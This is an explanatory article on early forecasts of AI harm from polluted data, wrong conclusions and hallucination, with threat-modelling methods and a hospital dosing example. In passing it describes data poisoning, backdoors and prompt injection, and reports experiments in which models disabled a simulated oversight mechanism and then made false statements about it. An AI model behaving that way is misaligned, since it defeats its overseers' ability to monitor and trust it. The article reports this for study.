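# Early predicted threats from AI systems: polluted data, wrong conclusions and hallucination

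## The three failures and how they lead to harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm simply by being wrong. Well before such systems could work for long on their own, forecasters and researchers identified three ways this could happen. False, hostile or machine-made material could pollute the data that a system learns from or reads. An algorithm could draw a wrong conclusion from genuine data. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could hallucinate, or present as fact a plausible falsehood that its sources don't support. The harm follows when a person or another piece of software acts on the output.

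### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text and gives out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a short word, a piece of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the function again on the longer text, and carries on until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its steps,

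$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

where each $w_i$ is a token. Suppose the text so far is "The usual daily dose is". The function might give a high probability to "50", a lower one to "500" and next to none to "purple". Nothing in this step looks the dose up. If the right figure appeared often in the text the model learned from, it will usually get the highest probability, and that is roughly what people mean when they say that a model "knows" something.

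The probabilities come from training. Developers first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. During pretraining, the model predicts each token of that text from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix what the function computes) to make the actual next token more probable. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model imitates sound and unsound text alike. Fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then reward outputs that people prefer. No one checks every statement in the pretraining text, because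 billions or trillions of examples are too many to check.

Pretraining also stops at some date, so developers often add retrieval. When a question comes in, a search program fetches web pages or documents and adds them to the text the model receives before it generates an answer. These pages don't change the model's weights. False material can therefore enter through training, where it can leave a lasting trace in the weights, or through retrieval, where it affects an answer only while the search keeps finding it.

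A system is a model together with its search, filters and interface. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A system that can also take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, is an agent. OpenAI's "dots" are everyday examples of agents. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot watches its user's email and calendar without being asked, browses the web on its own remote computer and can sign in to the user's accounts if the user allows it.

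Older predictive algorithms work differently. A hospital risk score takes a fixed list of measurements about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and recent test results, and turns them into one number, for instance the chance that the patient will deteriorate. A common form is

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}},$$

where the $x$'s are the measurements and the $b$'s are weights that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology, reported that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to predict the course or risks of patients on the wards. A risk score can go wrong because its records were false or because the pattern in them does not carry over to the patient at hand. It cannot invent a court case or a clinical trial, since all it ever returns is a number. A language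 model returns free text, and free text can contain any claim at all.

### One wrong dose, three causes

In an invented example, a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for the daily dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys. The assistant is a language model that retrieves information from the hospital's own documents and the web. The correct dose is 50 mg, but the assistant recommends 500 mg in a fluent sentence. The nurse's request is ordinary. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that looking up drug information was among clinicians' main uses of general chatbots in a survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses by the publisher Elsevier.

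The cause may be data pollution, in which the model accurately reproduces an error from its source. A web page that the search fetched may give 500 mg instead of 50 mg, or the pretraining text may have included pages with that mistake.

The assistant can also draw a wrong conclusion from accurate documents. For example, it might find a sound clinical trial in which 500 mg worked well, but the patients in that trial had healthy kidneys, and this patient's kidneys clear the drug far more slowly. The assistant's mistake is to assume that the same dose suits this patient.

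The remaining possibility is hallucination. The search finds nothing on kidney patients, and the pretraining text contained almost nothing about the drug. The function still assigns a probability to every next token, and "500" gets the highest because it is common in sentences about doses. The right output would have been a statement that the dose could not be found.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this. The researchers asked a leading open-source model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, which are 3 July, 15 June and 1 January when read in the day-and-month format the prompt asked for. These answers are easy to check, and all three are wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

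### How an investigator would tell them apart

It matters which failure occurred because each needs a different repair. Taking down a false page does nothing for an assistant that misapplies the results of good trials, and improving how an assistant reasons over documents does little when it has none to work from.

An investigator would start with the log, which records the question, the documents that the search fetched, the exact answer and the version of the model. If 500 mg appears in one of the documents, she compares it with the drug's official label. Even if the document is wrong, the model might have produced 500 mg without it, so she runs the question again several times with the document removed or corrected. If 500 mg no longer appears in the answers, the document very probably caused it.

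If the documents are right and contain enough to work out the correct dose, the error is in the inference. She can test this by supplying the missing step (that failing kidneys call for a lower dose) and seeing whether the answer changes to 50 mg.

The source of a wrong figure is hardest to identify when the documents have no bearing on the question. The figure may be a hallucination or may come from a false page in the pretraining text, and only a search of that text could show which. Outsiders can rarely search it, and Bengio and colleagues describe developers' openness about training data as limited and inconsistent. Outsiders are left with indirect evidence, mainly from asking the model the same question many times. A figure that the model learned from many pages tends to stay the same, while a hallucinated one tends to vary, as the birthdays did.

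Answers can scatter even when a model has a good source, so scatter is only a clue. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. The correct answer is one, and the question contained everything needed to find it.

The letter-counting case also shows that researchers use these terms differently. Kalai and colleagues follow earlier taxonomies and call the error an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the user's prompt, as opposed to an extrinsic one, which contradicts the training data or the outside world. Bengio and colleagues list hallucination and basic reasoning failure as separate problems, and the miscount fits better under reasoning failure. Under the definitions used here, it is a wrong conclusion because the model had a genuine source.

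Definitions of hallucination differ more sharply over polluted data. The dictionary entry quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm", covers the wrong dose whatever its cause. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a definition that does not depend on truth, under which a model hallucinates if it can produce statements outside the body of text its training data came from. By that definition, a model that copies 500 mg from a false page in its training text has not hallucinated, but a model would be hallucinating if it worked out a true dose that appears nowhere in that text. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a false statement of fact could never have its basis in training data that were all correct. Every such falsehood would then count as a hallucination under either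 definition, but this no longer holds once the data are polluted.

The three failures would overlap somewhat however they were defined, because one mechanism, the assignment of probabilities to tokens, produces all of them. When a model picks "500" because so many other drugs come in 500 mg doses, the error could be called either a wrong conclusion from genuine data or a hallucinated figure. The sensible test is whether any source bore on the nurse's question, though relevance is a matter of degree. One failure can also cause another. If someone publishes a hallucinated dose on a website, the next assistant to fetch that page takes in polluted data.

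### Accident, attack, mistake and lie

A false page may be the work of a tired typist or of someone who wants patients to come to harm. The cause makes no difference to the nurse, but it matters a great deal to anyone estimating the risk. The rate of accidental errors depends on how careless the sources are, and nobody chooses where the errors occur. An attacker picks the target, can try again after a repair, and may try to stay hidden, for example by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Deliberate pollution meant to change how a system behaves is called data poisoning. Bengio and colleagues also separate unintended failures from attacks. One of their examples of an attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or database so that an agent will act on them against its user's wishes. Attackers can also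 cause wrong conclusions with inputs built to mislead an algorithm, but hallucination can happen without an attacker.

Hallucination is also not lying in the usual sense, which means saying something one believes is false so that someone else will believe it. Whether a language model has anything like beliefs is contested, so Bengio and colleagues define deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. They cite laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Those statements covered up the models' actions, whereas the 500 mg figure conceals nothing, and the same gap in the sources could have produced 5 mg instead.

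Hallucination also differs from honest error. A pharmacist who relies on an outdated handbook is wrong, but she had grounds for her answer, and a colleague can trace the mistake to the handbook. Errors from polluted data and wrong conclusions are similar. A hallucination has no such source, though it is worded just as confidently. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a student bluffing in a written exam, which seems closer than either lying or honest error. They trace it to statistical pressures in training and to tests that reward guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the student knows that he is bluffing. However, they also cite research in which signals inside a model helped to predict whether its answer was right, so some trace of uncertainty may be present even when the wording shows none. Some writers prefer the term "confabulation" because human hallucinations involve perception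 and these errors do not.

### Why forecasters called these threats near-term

Each of the three failures can cause harm when someone relies on a system's answers, even if the system has no plan and no power to act. By late 2023, lawyers had already been fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed to be real, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions.

The older fear about AI is that systems will pursue their own goals against the wishes of the people in charge. Bengio and colleagues call the severe form loss of control. They say it would require systems capable of undermining human oversight, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities, and they reported that experts disagreed widely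 about how likely loss of control was. The remedies also differ, because accurate data and sound inference would have prevented the wrong dose but would make a system with harmful goals more effective. The two concerns are most similar in agents. If the hospital assistant could enter prescriptions itself, 500 mg might reach the patient before anyone had read the sentence, even though the system was not pursuing a goal of its own.

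Mediasat reported in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' medical questions, is more relevant to the nurse's case. Its monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, which also put use at 39.5 queries per active user per month. That comes to about 28 million queries a month. If one answer in 10,000 contained a wrong dose, a rate chosen only for illustration, clinicians would receive about 2,800 wrong doses every month.

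## What the early forecasts said

In forecasts published up to 2023, security researchers focused on attackers, so they wrote about poisoned data. Researchers who worried about accidents wrote about systems that draw wrong conclusions in unfamiliar conditions. People first complained about hallucination in translation and captioning software, and it was the last of the three problems to appear on threat lists.

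### Attackers and accidents, 2006 to 2018

Concern about poisoned data is much older than chatbots. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked what an attacker could do to programs that learn to filter spam or detect network intruders. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished program, whether the attacker wants one particular mistake or many, and whether the aim is to get hostile messages through or to cause so many errors that people switch the filter off. They reasoned from how learning algorithms work, and for one simple anomaly detector they derived a lower limit on the effort an attacker would need. They gave no dates or probabilities. Hallucination could not come up, because a spam filter only labels messages.

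*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. It leaves security to other work. It draws on the research literature, 170 papers by the count in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). It sets no time horizon and describes five problems that researchers could already run experiments on, illustrating each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It cannot ask a person about every stray object it might throw away. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out mopping strategies. It might also use harsh chemicals in an office after they worked well on a factory floor.

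The last of these is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues' discussion of it is the clearest early statement of the wrong-conclusion threat. They wanted a system to often perform well despite such a shift, and to detect when it was performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail at both, doing very poorly on noisy recordings while often being highly confident. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody would send the case to a human for checking.

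"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions polluted data only in passing, as "poorly curated training data". It also discusses language models, but the risk it describes is that a model will produce offensive text and confidently treat it as harmless. Amodei and colleagues also thought that systems that only output a recommendation typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", compared with machines that control something directly. By that reasoning, a hospital assistant that recommends the wrong dose would be a fairly minor concern.

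*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered the opposite side of the subject. It considered only people who set out to undermine someone else's security, and noted that earlier work had paid more attention to unintended problems such as algorithmic bias. The split was a choice of scope, since Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both documents. The report had 26 authors and built on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, where participants could speak without attribution. The two chairs and their co-authors then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and other specialists. The forecast covered the next five years, to early 2023.

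Brundage and colleagues listed data poisoning among the "novel unresolved vulnerabilities" of AI, along with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system misclassify them. In one of their scenarios, attackers quietly damage consumer models or plant backdoors in them. They warned that the scenarios were illustrations and that some might prove technically impossible within five years. They were more confident that attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems would become more typical unless adequate defences appeared, because the weaknesses had no known cure and the systems were spreading. They also pointed out that when many machines run the same AI system, one attack can make them all fail together.

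"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covers wrong conclusions only when an attacker causes them, for instance by changing a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. It does not cover models that invent facts on their own, because no attacker is involved.

### The London workshop of February 2019

Researchers at University College London (UCL) made the most elaborate attempt to rank these threats. Working with the university's Dawes Centre for Future Crime, they collected examples of crime involving AI from academic papers, news reports and fiction. They then brought together 31 delegates for two days. Fourteen were academics, 10 came from defence, the police and government, and 7 came from private companies. Most were based in Britain. The delegates looked up to 15 years ahead, three times as far as Brundage and colleagues, and could suggest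 additional crimes.

Groups of four to six delegates rated each crime on four scales. *Harm* meant damage to victims or to society. *Profit* meant achieving the criminal's aim, which could be money, terror or the ruin of someone's reputation. *Achievability* covered the state of the technology and the practical obstacles. A high score for *defeatability* meant, despite the name, that the crime was hard to stop. The delegates had to judge each scale separately, so they rated harm assuming the crime would succeed.

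For each scale a group had a board with 16 squares, arranged in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and moved the notes about until the mildest cases stood on the left and the worst on the right. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores over six groups and rescaled them so that the average crime scored zero on every scale. They combined the results as

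$$\text{threat}=\min(A+D,\;H+P),$$

where $A$ is achievability, $D$ difficulty of defeat, $H$ harm and $P$ profit. The sum $A+D$ stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and $H+P$ for how bad it would be. Because the formula keeps only the smaller sum, a crime needs both to rank high. Take an invented crime with $H+P=2$ and $A+D=-1$. Its threat score is −1, and it would stay at −1 if the harm were twice as great.

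The organisers described 20 crimes in three bands, although they gave the number of rated categories as 18. Fake audio and video of real people ranked highest. The high band also included driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (fraudulent messages written for each victim), disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

Data poisoning ranked in the middle band, alongside military robots, attack drones and fraudulent "AI" products that do not work. The delegates thought it could do serious harm. Someone might train an airport X-ray scanner to overlook a weapon, or bias an automated investment adviser so that it moved the market in a direction he knew in advance. The more widely people used and trusted a data source, the more damage its corruption could do. But the delegates also thought that such sources were hard to alter because so many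 people watched them, and they rated data poisoning low on achievability, which a large potential harm could not offset under the formula.

The workshop touched on the other failures only as ways to commit crime. The delegates rated the exploitation of biased algorithms low, giving the manipulation of video recommendations and search rankings as examples, and remarked that it was already widespread. They rated AI-written fake news high. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release. The delegates were concerned about harm to elections and genuine journalism, though fake articles can also end up in training data. The workshop did not cover hallucination, which is unsurprising given its focus on crime.

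The ranking came from one meeting of mostly British delegates, and the organisers themselves called its results speculative and influenced by the worries of the time. They had too little data to analyse how far the six groups disagreed, and no firm basis for weighting the four scales against one another. The delegates also sorted the crimes on a board with a fixed number of squares, which forced some crimes into the middle however dangerous the delegates thought they were. "Moderate" therefore means that data poisoning seemed less worrying than fake video and more worrying than art forgery. It doesn't show how often anyone expected poisoning to happen.

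### The Microsoft and Harvard list

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) followed nine months later with a more technical inventory. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, wrote it for software developers, lawyers and policymakers who could not keep up with more than 200 papers on attacks in two years. They tried out an early version with Microsoft's own engineers and 23 outside partners, then revised it. The inventory is a "living document" that lists 11 intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and 6 unintentional ones. It does not rank them or give a time horizon.

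The intentional failures include poisoning and backdoors. In one example, which closely resembles the nurse's case, researchers added malicious records to a medical dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The malicious records made up 8% of the training data and changed the predicted dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether each attack breaks any technical rule about access, and concluded that poisoning does not. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, learned partly from its past conversations, so anyone with an account could feed it hostile ones. The London delegates thought poisoning was hard to achieve, but they were thinking of trusted sources under frequent scrutiny, while Tay learned from any user who talked to it. The difficulty of poisoning a system depends on which kind of source it learns from. Neither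 group discussed models trained on a large part of the public web.

Wrong conclusions account for most of the unintentional failures. In one experiment two game-playing programs learned to reach a goal without touching lava, and both failed when the researchers moved the lava slightly. Image recognisers make mistakes when images contain fog or noise, or when the brightness changes. Kumar and colleagues also list failure to test a system in realistic conditions, and note that wind is more likely to remove a stop sign than an attacker is to alter one.

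Hallucination is not among the 17 failures listed. The definition of an unintentional failure, a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", might have covered it, since a model that picks the most probable next token is doing what its training rewarded. But the examples are robots, game players and image recognisers. Two years later, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cited the list and gave four examples of unintentional failure, all already on the list: reward hacking, side effects, distribution shift and natural adversarial examples.

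### How hallucination entered the lists

Researchers had already been using the word for years. In computer vision around 2000, "hallucinating" a face meant sharpening a blurred picture by deliberately filling in plausible detail. The word became a criticism when software began to generate sentences. Lee, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that a small change to a source sentence could make a translation program produce fluent output unrelated to the original. In the same year Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted the objects that captions mentioned but the pictures did not contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied the word to automatic summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. The distinction Kalai and colleagues use between intrinsic and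 extrinsic hallucinations goes back to such work.

In all of these tasks, people can check the output against its source. Anyone with the photograph can see that there is no bench in it. This probably helps explain why researchers treated hallucination as a quality defect to measure and reduce, while the threat lists did not include it. Hallucination becomes a threat when people ask a model open questions and have no source at hand to check the answers against.

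Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, took that step in *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*. They drew on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences to list 21 risks in six areas, and gave no time horizon. One area, misinformation, includes material harm from false medical or legal information, such as wrong doses. Their explanation is close to the modern one. A model learns which statements are likely, and a likely statement need not be true. They also covered what a model picks up from biased or toxic training text, and how people come to rely too much on a system that seems human. They did not list deliberate poisoning of the training data.

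### Two British assessments of late 2023

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the next forecasts focused on language models. The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Generative AI means systems that create text, images, audio or video. The report combined research, intelligence assessments and expert opinion, left out military uses, and looked about 18 months ahead.

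The analysts' central claim was that generative AI would be "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". Fraud, for example, is old, but software lets more people attempt it, faster and against more victims. The analysts still expected a sharp increase in the speed and scale of some threats, and they called the total risk significant. They also thought that unanticipated risks would "almost certainly" emerge.

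All three failures appear among the risks that the government judged most significant. Data poisoning is listed as part of a "new attack surface" created when organisations build generative AI into critical functions. The analysts used the word "pollution" to describe what bots and synthetic media could do to public information, and they thought such media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. They were concerned about public trust rather than the training of later models. Wrong conclusions appear in the form of biased and discriminatory systems. Hallucination is mentioned only in brackets, as an example of the opaque processes that could compromise human decisions.

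The UK government also attached a scale that turns words into percentages. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "likely" 55–75% and "almost certain" 95–100%. This is more than any of the earlier lists offered, and it makes some claims quite definite, such as that full automation of hacking by 2025 was "unlikely". But the analysts did not use the scale for poisoning, pollution or hallucination. They wrote that something "could" happen or that a practice "risks" it, which is compatible with almost any outcome. "More likely to amplify than to create" isn't on the scale either, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. A hospital chatbot that invents a dose could be classed as an amplified form of the old risk of medical error or as a new risk.

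In December, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) agreed that the technology mostly amplified old risks, but they shifted attention from the attacker to the user. Between June and September they interviewed 50 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, individually or in focus groups. They recruited participants for their expertise, then found others through participants' recommendations. This is a sound way to gather informed opinion, but readers can't treat the answers as a poll.

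Janjeva and colleagues argued that people tend to trust language models too much and may become reluctant to challenge their output. They pointed out that a propagandist loses little when a model writes a bad fake, whereas an intelligence analyst who believes a false summary may cause a serious breach. They discussed hallucination by name and recalled that Alphabet, Google's parent company, briefly lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in its first public demonstration. For intelligence work, they recommended explicit on-screen warnings about accuracy.

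Janjeva and colleagues call the wider problem "improper AI adoption", meaning the misguided use of AI in places such as public services or critical infrastructure, partly out of fear of missing out. Many interviewees (they do not say how many) thought incidental risks of this kind were a greater threat than hostile states or lone attackers. Disinformation was still the risk interviewees mentioned most often, though it may not have been the one they feared most. Two years later, *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorted 15 failures of language-model applications into three groups and listed hallucinations first among the failures of reasoning.

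Only three of the eight forecasts and lists from 2006 to 2023 set a period within which anyone could check them. Brundage and colleagues' five-year period ended in early 2023, the UK government's ended in 2025, and the London workshop's runs to about 2034.

| Forecast or list | Horizon | How the view was formed | Polluted data | Wrong conclusions | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | None | Analysis of learning algorithms | Central, as attacks on training | Only when an attacker causes them | Not applicable to filters |
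| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | None | Literature survey | Poorly curated data, in passing | Central, as distribution shift | Not one of the five problems |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | 5 years | Expert workshop and later research | Poisoning, an unresolved vulnerability | Only when an attacker causes them | Outside the scope |
| UCL workshop, 2019 | Up to 15 years | Ranking by 31 delegates | Poisoning, middle band; fake news, high band | Exploitation of bias, low band | Absent |
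| Kumar and colleagues, 2019 | None | Literature, tested with 23 partners | Poisoning and backdoors | Most of the 6 unintentional failures | Absent |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | None | Literature from several disciplines | Biased and toxic text; poisoning not listed | Bias and unequal performance | Present, as misinformation |
| UK government, October 2023 | To 2025 | Research, intelligence and expert opinion | Poisoning and polluted public information | Biased and discriminatory systems | One word in a bracket |
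| Janjeva and colleagues, December 2023 | None | 50 participants, literature and a workshop | Disinformation, the most-mentioned risk | Unreliable output in high-stakes decisions | Discussed by name, with over-trust |

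## How a threat model is built

A threat model describes what can go wrong in a system, the steps that would lead to it, how likely it is, and what harm it would do. For example, to do much about "data poisoning", a hospital needs to know which documents could mislead its staff, how a false dose in one of them could reach a patient, and how often that might happen.

Some people use the term more narrowly. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a threat model as an account of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. He adds that AI systems can also misbehave unpredictably on innocent input. An analyst who thought only about attackers would leave out these failures, such as a dose that the model invented by itself. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI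 Risk Management*, point out that people who study advanced AI sometimes use the term to mean the threats that an AI system poses to society.

### Drawing the system

A threat model starts with a diagram of the people, programs and data stores in a system, with arrows showing what passes between them. For the hospital assistant, arrows run from the nurse to the search program, from the hospital's files and the web to the model, and from the model back to the nurse. Another arrow runs from the training text to the model, which was trained on it months earlier.

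The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the places where material crosses between a party the hospital controls and one it doesn't. The hospital's dosing guide is on one side and the web is on the other. If the assistant treats pages from both sides alike, the analyst has found a weakness without estimating anything.

Rescorla's list of parties that can misbehave is a useful check on the diagram: the model's provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, the outside material that users give it, and the outside systems it contacts. The outside material from users is easy to forget, as when a nurse pastes in a referral letter written by a stranger.

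The next step is to list what could be harmed: the patient, the patient's records and the hospital's ability to keep working. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a risk assessment of a healthcare system built on a language model, includes misdiagnosis and unauthorised procedures among the outcomes to prevent. It uses attack trees, branching diagrams that show the ways an attacker could bring about each outcome. The same act can appear at different points in two trees. For example, tampering with the model may lead directly to a misdiagnosis, but it leads to an unauthorised procedure only if another part of the system acts on the result.

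### Attackers

For each attack, the analyst writes down the adversary's goal, knowledge and access. Suppose a fraudulent seller wants a hospital's AI assistant to recommend his product. He guesses that it searches the web, and he can publish web pages but can't change the hospital's files. Restricting the search to approved sites would probably stop him, but it wouldn't stop an angry employee with permission to edit the dosing guide.

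The standard vocabulary for this step comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes it as AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The scheme resembles the one Barreno and colleagues drew up for spam filters in 2006, but is much larger. An attacker may want to make the system unusable (an availability violation), make it give wrong outputs (integrity) or extract private information (privacy). With generative systems, an attacker may also want to get around the limits on their use. Data poisoning comes under both availability and integrity, so an analyst who writes "poisoning" still has to say whether the attacker wants a useless assistant or one that gives wrong answers about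 a single drug. The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it does not cover ordinary hallucination.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue from an American non-profit research organisation, is better for working out an attacker's route. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, or intermediate aims of an attack, such as reconnaissance, gaining access, keeping that access and doing damage. Each tactic includes particular techniques, which MITRE grades as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. The general technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as software, models and data, is Realized, but the narrower one of acquiring datasets is only Demonstrated. Reading a target's technical blogs is easy, but it is graded only Feasible. The grade appears to reflect how much evidence there is that attackers use a technique, rather than how difficult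 the technique is or how likely they are to use it.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes a top ten of risks for language-model applications. It is a checklist for developers who need to release a product and don't have time for a long taxonomy. The 2025 edition has an entry for poisoned data and models and another for misinformation, which includes hallucination and excessive reliance on hallucinated output. It covers accidental threats more broadly than the NIST taxonomy, but ten headings can't describe the risks at a particular hospital. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that all such lists may look complete when nobody has the data to show that they are.

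### Accidents

An accident has no adversary to describe, so the analyst goes through the parts of the system and asks how each could fail and what would catch the failure. Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The search program might fetch an old edition of the dosing guide, which a check of its date would catch. The model might apply results from a trial of patients with healthy kidneys to a patient whose kidneys are failing. A pharmacist could catch that if she saw the kidney results. If the search finds nothing, the model might invent a dose. Software could block this by rejecting any dose without a supporting document. The nurse might also accept the answer without opening the document.

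A related method, the hazard and operability study, helps people think of failures they would otherwise miss. The team takes each flow in the diagram and applies a fixed set of words to it, such as "no", "more" and "less". For example, "no document" leads the team to the invented dose, and "more documents" might lead someone to ask what happens when two guides disagree.

FMEA works best when harm begins with a part that breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic hazard analysis for accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback they get. For each control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it were missing, taken when it shouldn't be, taken too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued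 too long. In the hospital, the pharmacist controls the dose by approving or blocking it. Suppose her screen shows the drug and a dose of 500 mg, which is normal for most patients, but not the kidney results. She approves it, and the patient gets ten times the right dose even though her software worked and she followed the procedure. The fix is to change her screen, which someone looking only for a faulty component might never consider.

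### Why multiplied scores mislead

Having listed the failures, the team has to decide which to deal with first. In FMEA the usual way is to score each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence ($O$), severity ($S$) and detection ($D$), where a high $D$ means that the failure is likely to go unnoticed. The product is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN}=O\times S\times D.$$

The scores are ordinal, like finishing positions in a race. Second place is ahead of third, but the positions don't show by how much, and multiplying them gives a figure with no clear meaning. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy study, acknowledges that its own scores are ordinal quantities assigned by experts rather than measured risks.

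In an invented example, a fatal dose scores 2 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 5 for detection, which multiply to 90. An unnecessary night in hospital scores 4, 5 and 5, which multiply to 100, so it ranks first. If an occurrence score of 2 means once in 10,000 queries and a score of 4 means once in 1,000, the unnecessary night is ten times as common and should rank first only if ten such nights are worse than one death. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary numbers given to the severity levels. If the committee had numbered the same two levels 10 and 4, which keeps them in the same order, the products would have been 100 and 80 and the fatal dose would have ranked first.

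*Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* (2020) repeats the criticism that the formula treats the three scores as equally important, which is not always realistic. The scores also vary with the people who assign them. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which applies FMEA to AI that reads medical scans, calls the formula's result "a rather uncertain figure of merit". One of its examples, an input outside the range the model can handle, gets a detection score of only 3 because the faulty output should be fairly easy to spot. Errors are much less likely to be easy to spot in a language model's output, because it states wrong doses as fluently as right ones.

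Multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score, as *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* does, has the same weakness. So does adding scores, as the London workshop did to rank AI crimes. Scores can still help start a discussion quickly, and the list of failures is useful whatever the scores are.

### A chain of probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain gives the probability of the whole chain, provided that each one is conditional on the steps before it. The chain for a false page that reaches the hospital assistant through retrieval has four steps. The values below are illustrative assumptions.

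| Step | What the number has to measure | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| A false page exists ($E$) | Share of dose queries for which some page within the search's reach gives a wrong dose | 0.01 |
| The search retrieves it ($R$) | Share of those queries in which the search fetches that page | 0.2 |
| The assistant repeats it ($C$) | Share of those retrievals that end with the wrong dose in the answer | 0.5 |
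| Someone acts on it ($A$) | Share of those wrong answers that get past human review | 0.1 |

The probability that a query ends in harm is then

$$P(\text{harm})=P(E)\,P(R\mid E)\,P(C\mid E,R)\,P(A\mid E,R,C),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". The result is $0.01\times0.2\times0.5\times0.1=0.0001$, or one in 10,000 queries. In a million queries that makes 100 harms, if every wrong dose that someone acts on counts as a harm.

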